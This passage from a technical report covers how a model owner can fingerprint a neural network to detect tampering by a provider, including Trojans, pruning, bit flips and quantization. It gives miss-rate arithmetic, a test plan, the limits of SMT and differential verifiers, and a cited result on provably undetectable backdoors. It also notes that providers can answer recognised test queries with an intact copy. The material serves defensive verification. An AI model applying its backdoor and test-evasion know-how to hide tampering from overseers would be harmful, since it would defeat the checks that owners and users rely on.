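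The result for last-layer fine-tuning is surprising, because the He-type search measures sensitivity to exactly those weights. A likely reason is that the search selects inputs whose outputs change a lot, but a large change flips the label only if the input is close enough to a decision boundary. Hoque and colleagues note that their version maximizes the gradient of a combined log-probability and does not search for boundaries. For a yes-or-no network, the slope of log p with respect to the logit is 1 − p, which is greatest when p is close to 0, far from the boundary. The score based on plain probabilities instead favours inputs near the boundary. The low flip rates may therefore be partly due to the choice of score, as well as to the owner seeing only labels. An owner who sees probabilities could detect more tampering with the same inputs.

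The tampering was also milder than in the original experiments. Fine-tuning stopped after the first visible effect, and the program chose bit flips that would affect few predictions. Such changes are hard to detect, but some also do little harm to users.

An earlier comparison by Bai and colleagues was more favourable to He-type inputs. They tested ten modified networks for each of six types of tampering and found that, for Trojans on two datasets, a single He-type input did better than an IBSF input on a two-way tie, by 3.7 and 2.1 per cent. They attribute this to the heavy changes that Trojans make to the last layer. IBSF inputs did better when more classes were tied. Attacks aimed at a single image were the hardest to detect. For targeted attacks on one dataset, an input on a two-way tie detected 35.7 per cent and one on a ten-way tie detected 65.2 per cent. If the attacks had shifted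 exactly tied scores at random, these rates would have been about 50 and 90 per cent, so a subtle attack may not change the order of even nearly tied scores.

### Why a flip rate is not a miss rate

A flip rate counts pairs of one input and one network. A miss rate concerns a whole fingerprint, which fails only if none of its inputs reacts. If every input had the same chance f of changing its label in every tampered network, and the inputs behaved independently, n inputs would all fail with probability

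(1 − f)ⁿ

To detect 95 per cent of the networks, the owner would need the chance that every input misses the tampering to be at most 0.05. With a detection rate of 13.0 per cent per input, that takes 22 inputs, since 0.87²² is about 0.047. The owner would need 41 genuine images, at 7.1 per cent each, but only five SDBF inputs, at 49.4 per cent each.

Tampered networks differ greatly in how many labels they change. Suppose an owner faces 100 tampered networks that change the label on an average of 13 per cent of inputs. If each network changes the label on 13 per cent of inputs, 22 inputs reveal about 95 of the networks. If 13 networks change every label and 87 change none, the average is the same, but a single input reveals the 13 networks and further inputs reveal no more.

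The figures for the six types of change lie between these extremes. Applying the formula to each type separately gives a more realistic estimate than using the overall average. With 22 He-type inputs, the owner would miss almost every network with last-layer fine-tuning or bit flips, 11 per cent of the pruned networks, and about 1 per cent or less of the others. The average miss rate would be 35 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent estimated from the overall average. With 41 genuine images, it would be 34 per cent.

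The ranking of He-type inputs and genuine images can even reverse as the number of queries grows. With 22 queries each, He-type inputs would miss 35 per cent of changes and genuine images 45 per cent. With 100 queries each, genuine images would miss only 22 per cent, but He-type inputs would still miss 33 per cent because they can barely detect two types of change. SDBF inputs would need nine queries to bring the average miss rate below 5 per cent, instead of the five that the overall flip rate suggests.

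These estimates are still optimistic because networks within each type also differ. For example, storing weights in 4 bits usually changes more labels than storing them in 8 bits, and the networks with the fewest changed labels account for most of the misses. An owner therefore has to measure the miss rate directly by recording which whole fingerprints fail on which networks.

He and colleagues report high detection rates for selected inputs tested against a few substantial attacks, while Hoque and colleagues report low flip rates for individual inputs tested against a wide range of changes, many of them slight. These results are compatible, but an owner cannot tell from either set of rates how well a particular fingerprint protects a particular network.

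### A test plan for the owner

The following plan works for inputs from either search. It adapts the design of Bai and colleagues, who tested 100 random selections of inputs on each of ten modified networks, for a total of 1,000 tests per type of tampering. That design is good for comparing methods, but an owner needs to test the actual inputs that will go to the provider, and should choose them before making the test networks.

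1. **Make many tampered networks.** Repeat each attack with different random seeds, triggers and target labels. Ten networks without a miss still allow a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 5 per cent takes 59 networks without a miss, and showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299. Repeating a test with new inputs on the same network does not replace a new network.

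2. **Include types of change that played no part in the search.** If a solver query assumed higher output weights, the tests should include Trojans that also change hidden weights, as well as poisoning, fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and bit flips. Otherwise the tests repeat the assumptions that they should check.

3. **Vary the strength.** If δ is the weight change in a simulated attack, the owner can also test networks with the weights W + tδ, for values of t between 0 and 1. This needs no retraining and shows how weak a change the fingerprint can detect. The owner should check whether each weakened Trojan still responds to its trigger, because missing a Trojan that no longer works matters less.

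4. **Compare with genuine images.** Use the same number of queries and the same alarm rule, and include the natural images from which the sensitive inputs started. If those images reveal the same networks, the search has added nothing.

5. **Count false alarms for the whole fingerprint.** The benign runs of N that set the detection threshold can serve here too. An alarm on any one input condemns the provider, so false alarms add up. If each input had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a fingerprint of 22 inputs would raise one about 2.2 per cent of the time.

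6. **Use the provider's real output format.** Round the probabilities or discard them exactly as the provider does, then apply the same comparison rule to all the networks, tampered and benign.

7. **Record misses by type and by number of queries.** The owner should report the share of networks missed with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 inputs, separately for each type of change. An overall average depends on how many networks of each type the owner happened to make. The number of queries should come from the hardest type that the owner needs to detect. If the miss rate for that type stops falling as inputs are added, the owner needs a different kind of input, such as one near a boundary or one from a new solver query for that change.

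If the owner uses the results to replace weak inputs, they need to test the final fingerprint on a fresh set of tampered networks, because inputs chosen for doing well on one set will usually do worse on the next.

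## What a found input, a failed search and a passed test prove

Tests on simulated attacks give the owner a statistical estimate of the miss rate. A solver's answer is a logical statement, but it holds only for the conditions and weight changes in the query.

### When the search finds an input

"Sat" means that, if all arithmetic is exact, the returned input meets every condition in the query for the weight changes the query covers. When only the output weights change, the owner can check this without trusting the solver by running N on the input, reading off the last hidden activations A, and calculating l · A, where l lists the smallest assumed weight changes. If the result is at least ε̄ and the other conditions hold, the input is good, whether the solver or gradient ascent found it.

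If the attack changes hidden weights, the input is certain to reveal every change in the range only if a second search, for a change that the input misses, returns "unsat". The owner then depends on a proof even though the first search found an input.

The check also has to use the rounded image that the owner will send. Rounding moves each pixel by at most 1/510 of the brightness scale, but these shifts can add up. If each of 196 pixels changes l · A by 0.5 per unit of brightness, rounding can lower l · A by up to 0.19.

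Computer arithmetic matters most for inputs that barely meet or miss a condition. Suppose a query asks for an output of at least 0.5 and the highest possible output is 0.49995. The correct answer is "unsat", but another program might return the input that produces 0.49995. The verification competition's earlier rules allowed a tolerance on the conditions themselves, so the judges could have had to accept both answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that, in 2026, such a near miss still earned full points for the program that returned it, but no longer counted as evidence against a program that had answered "unsat". They concede that the judges' own run of the network also rounds its results, so a different software version could change the verdict on a borderline input.

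### When the search finds nothing

Only an "unsat" result from the solver shows that no input in the stated domain meets the conditions. If the gradient search stalls, or the solver returns "unknown" or times out, such an input may still exist.

Even a correct "unsat" applies only to the query as written. If the query allowed only small alterations of one photograph, a different photograph may still reveal the tampering. The owner can remove conditions from the query one at a time to see which ones make it impossible to satisfy. Many SMT solvers help by reporting an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the conditions that cannot all be true together.

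A wrong "unsat" is hard to notice because it comes with no example to check. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every query in a set about image classifiers, and no other program found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou used. Zhou and colleagues built their networks with planted solutions to expose such errors, and found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

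In 2026 the judges still counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum as wrong or lacking a valid input, though five of the 13 programs had no such errors. These counts may be too low, since judges can usually detect a false "unsat" only when another program finds an input. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of "unsat" as a long-term goal for the competition.

If the owner is searching for inputs, a false "unsat" only loses them one usable input. It is more serious when they are searching for weight changes that an input fails to detect, because they will wrongly believe that the input detects every change in the range. This weakens the fingerprint without the owner knowing, so an "unsat" from a search for weight changes is worth confirming with another program.

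A property proved for exact arithmetic can also fail in the program that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function x / (|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic. In float32, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994.

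One remedy is to verify the program code, including its rounding, but this rarely succeeded when Manino and colleagues tried it with eight general-purpose software verifiers. They used 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent, and left the rest undecided. Neural network verifiers, which treat the numbers as exact, do much better.

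*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the gap can involve more than small errors. The researchers built networks that behave normally as mathematical functions but misbehave on particular hardware or software, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. A proof about a network's weights therefore doesn't guarantee how the network will behave on every machine.

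The gap matters less for a fingerprint than for a safety proof. Nobody can run all of the infinitely many inputs that a safety proof covers, but the owner can run each of a fingerprint's few inputs on every set-up the contract permits. The provider's answers also come from the real service, so they reflect its actual hardware and rounding.

### When the provider's answer differs

If the served network's output differs from the stored output by more than the detection threshold, something has probably changed. The cause may be a Trojan, but the provider may also have compressed the network, loaded an old version by mistake, or installed faulty software. Docena and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that a positive test means the attack is present.

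The size of the difference does not identify the cause either. In the toy network with h = max(x − y, 0) and the logit 4h − 1, the input x = 0.9 and y = 0.1 gives a logit of 2.2. If the provider's answer corresponds to a logit of 3.0, someone may have raised the output weight from 4 to 5, raised the bias from −1 to −0.2, or multiplied both hidden weights by 1.25.

A second input can narrow down the possible changes, even if it isn't a sensitive one. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.7 the hidden neuron outputs 0, so a changed bias gives a logit of −0.2, while the other two changes leave it at −1. No input can distinguish those two changes, because multiplying the hidden weights by 1.25 has exactly the same effect as raising the output weight from 4 to 5.

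How strongly a difference points to tampering depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose the owner puts the chance of tampering at 10 per cent before the test, and the fingerprint detects 65 per cent of tampered networks. If it also raises a false alarm for 2.2 per cent of intact ones, the chance of tampering after an alarm is

(0.1 × 0.65) / (0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.022) ≈ 77 per cent

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it is almost 99 per cent. Before accusing the provider, the owner should therefore repeat the query and run N with the software and number format the provider says it uses.

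### When the provider's answer matches

A matching answer rules out only the changes that the input was certain to reveal. Which changes these are depends on how the query treated the weight change δ.

The earlier example network has h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Its owner expects an attack to raise the first output weight by 0.05 to 0.25, and counts a logit change of at least 0.03 as tampering. The input (0.8, 0.8), found by the every-δ query, gives h₁ = 0.6 and h₂ = 0. If the logit changes by less than 0.03 on this input, the first weight has risen by less than 0.05, so the expected attack did not take place. The input (0.56, 0.56), found by the free-δ query, gives h₁ = 0.12 and h₂ = 0. If the logit changes by less than 0.03 on this input, the owner can conclude only that the weight rose by less than 0.25, which excludes a rise of exactly 0.25 but no other rise in the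 expected range.

Both conclusions assume that the hidden weights and the bias have not changed, because a lower bias can cancel the effect of a higher output weight.

Docena and colleagues write that a negative test cannot guarantee the network's integrity, because their query covered only a typical Trojan.

For changes the query doesn't cover, the owner has only the measured miss rate to rely on. If the owner again starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of tampering and the miss rate is 35 per cent, a passed test lowers that suspicion to about 3.7 per cent. A miss rate of 5 per cent would lower it to about 0.6 per cent. These figures are reliable only if the simulated attacks used to measure the miss rate resemble real ones.

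They also assume that the provider uses the same network for test queries as for all others. Hoque and colleagues found that providers can often recognise test queries. If a provider answers those with an intact copy, a passed test leaves the chance of tampering at 10 per cent.

### Proving that two known networks agree

To be sure that the provider's network behaves like N, the owner would have to show that no input makes the two networks' outputs differ by more than a permitted amount. This is difficult even for someone who has copies of both networks.

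In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues used the solver Z3 on a laptop to search for inputs on which two networks differ, mostly with networks that classify handwritten digits. A result of "unsat" would prove that the networks agree. Depending on the test, two networks counted as different if any output differed, if the differences between their logits added up to at least 5, if one logit differed by at least 10, or if the top label differed. The time limit was ten minutes for all pairs except identical copies.

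| Networks compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Two identical copies with 7,960 weights | Proved to agree in under 3 seconds |
| One hidden layer against two, in five sizes | Differing input found within 2 minutes in 19 of 20 queries; the other ran out of memory |
| One of 7,960 weights altered | Both limits on logit differences proved in 30 seconds each; no answer about labels |
| Two of 7,960 weights altered | No answer to any of the three queries |

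Separately trained networks differ on so many inputs that the solver soon finds one. Identical copies are also easy. Z3 handled a pair with 5.6 million weights each in about 25 minutes, probably because it could match the two sets of formulas line by line. The hardest pairs differed slightly, as a carefully tampered network differs from the original. Three versions of a steering controller, saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training, were similarly hard to compare. Z3 found some difference between each pair in two seconds, but it could not determine in ten minutes whether the outputs of any pair ever differed by 0.5 or more.

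Even the successes with one altered weight prove less than they seem to, because the second proof follows from the first. If the logit differences can never add up to 5, no single logit can differ by 10.

A short calculation would have settled one of the queries that timed out. Eleftheriadis and colleagues altered the weights by at most 0.1, and pixels range from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the weights lead into the hidden layer, so about 97 per cent of random pairs consist of two such weights. Changing both by 0.1 can shift the sums of their neurons by at most 0.2 in total, and a ReLU never enlarges a shift. For the logit differences to add up to 5, the ten weights leading out of one of these neurons would need absolute values totalling at least 25, which would be unusually large. Z3 did not find this shortcut because its query described two full networks and did not use the fact that they were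 almost the same.

### Tracking the difference instead of the networks

Differential verification programs have that shortcut built in. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) bounds the difference between each pair of matching neurons in the two networks, layer by layer.

Suppose a neuron outputs a in the first network and a' in the second, and the next layer multiplies these by w and w'. The new difference is

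wa − w'a' = w(a − a') + (w − w')a'

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. For example, let a and a' both lie between 0 and 1, with w = 4 and w' = 4.1. If the program calculates limits for each network separately, it finds outputs from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 4.1, so the difference could be anything from −4.1 to 4. If it instead uses the fact that a and a' are equal, the first term vanishes and the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.

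*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the method to two copies of the same small network. The calculated difference is exactly zero, which proves that the copies agree. Separate bounds for each network accumulate errors and don't show whether the copies agree.

ReLUs make the calculation less exact. If both neurons always pass their values on, the difference passes through unchanged. If the program can't determine whether one or both will do so, it may have to use a wider range that is certain to contain the true difference. When the final limits are too loose, the program splits the input range in half and tries each half. Teuber and colleagues do not guarantee that this leads to an answer.

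VeryDiff's developers tested the program on pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and pairs of digit classifiers. In each pair, the second network was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. They checked whether the two networks' outputs could differ by more than a set amount.

| Networks | Program | Proved to agree | Differing input found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
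| Collision avoidance | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
| Digit classifiers | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| Digit classifiers | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |

VeryDiff was typically about 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN on the collision-avoidance queries that both programs solved. But α,β-CROWN found far more differing inputs for the digit classifiers, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to its gradient-based attacks. Gradient search or α,β-CROWN is therefore the better starting point for an owner who needs a sensitive input for a known modification, and a differential verifier is better for proving that two versions agree. The comparison dates from 2024, and α,β-CROWN has changed since.

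The proofs for the digit classifiers cover only small alterations of particular images. Over a large range of inputs, two different networks almost always label some inputs differently, because even a slight weight change moves the boundary between classes. Tracking the difference between the networks doesn't solve this, because even a tiny difference can change the label when two classes are nearly tied.

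Teuber and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the two networks to agree on the label only where the first is confident. If the first network gives a class a probability of at least 0.9, that class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least log 9, or about 2.2. Suppose the program has shown that no logit differs by more than 1 between the networks. Then the leading logit can fall by at most 1 and any other can rise by at most 1, so a lead of at least about 0.2 remains and the label stays the same.

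With this condition, proofs can cover much larger ranges of inputs. On classifiers for particle-physics data, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN. Teuber and colleagues show that finding a violation is still NP-hard, as is finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different labels.

Other researchers reuse earlier proofs or accept weaker ones. *MUC-G4* (2025) tests whether the unsatisfiable cores from proofs about an original network still hold for a compressed version. The cores often held when compression only reduced the precision of the weights, but pruning changed the neurons' behaviour more and slowed the search. The method's overall speed was still unsatisfactory. *SimCert* (2026) offers probabilistic certificates that a compressed network behaves like the original.

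All these methods need both networks, so they cannot show that a served network is untampered if the owner has never seen it. They are still useful before deployment. If a provider asks to run a pruned copy to save money, the owner can obtain the file, prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from N's, and then make the fingerprint from the approved copy.

### Beyond test queries

Better search methods cannot expose every tampered network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some modifications change a network's answers only on inputs that no efficient search can find.

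An owner who needs stronger assurance has to ask the provider for evidence beyond the network's answers. With hardware attestation, a secure processor signs a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. With a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider attaches a proof to each answer showing that it came from the agreed weights. Attestation requires special hardware and trust in its manufacturer, while producing a cryptographic proof takes far more computation than running the network.
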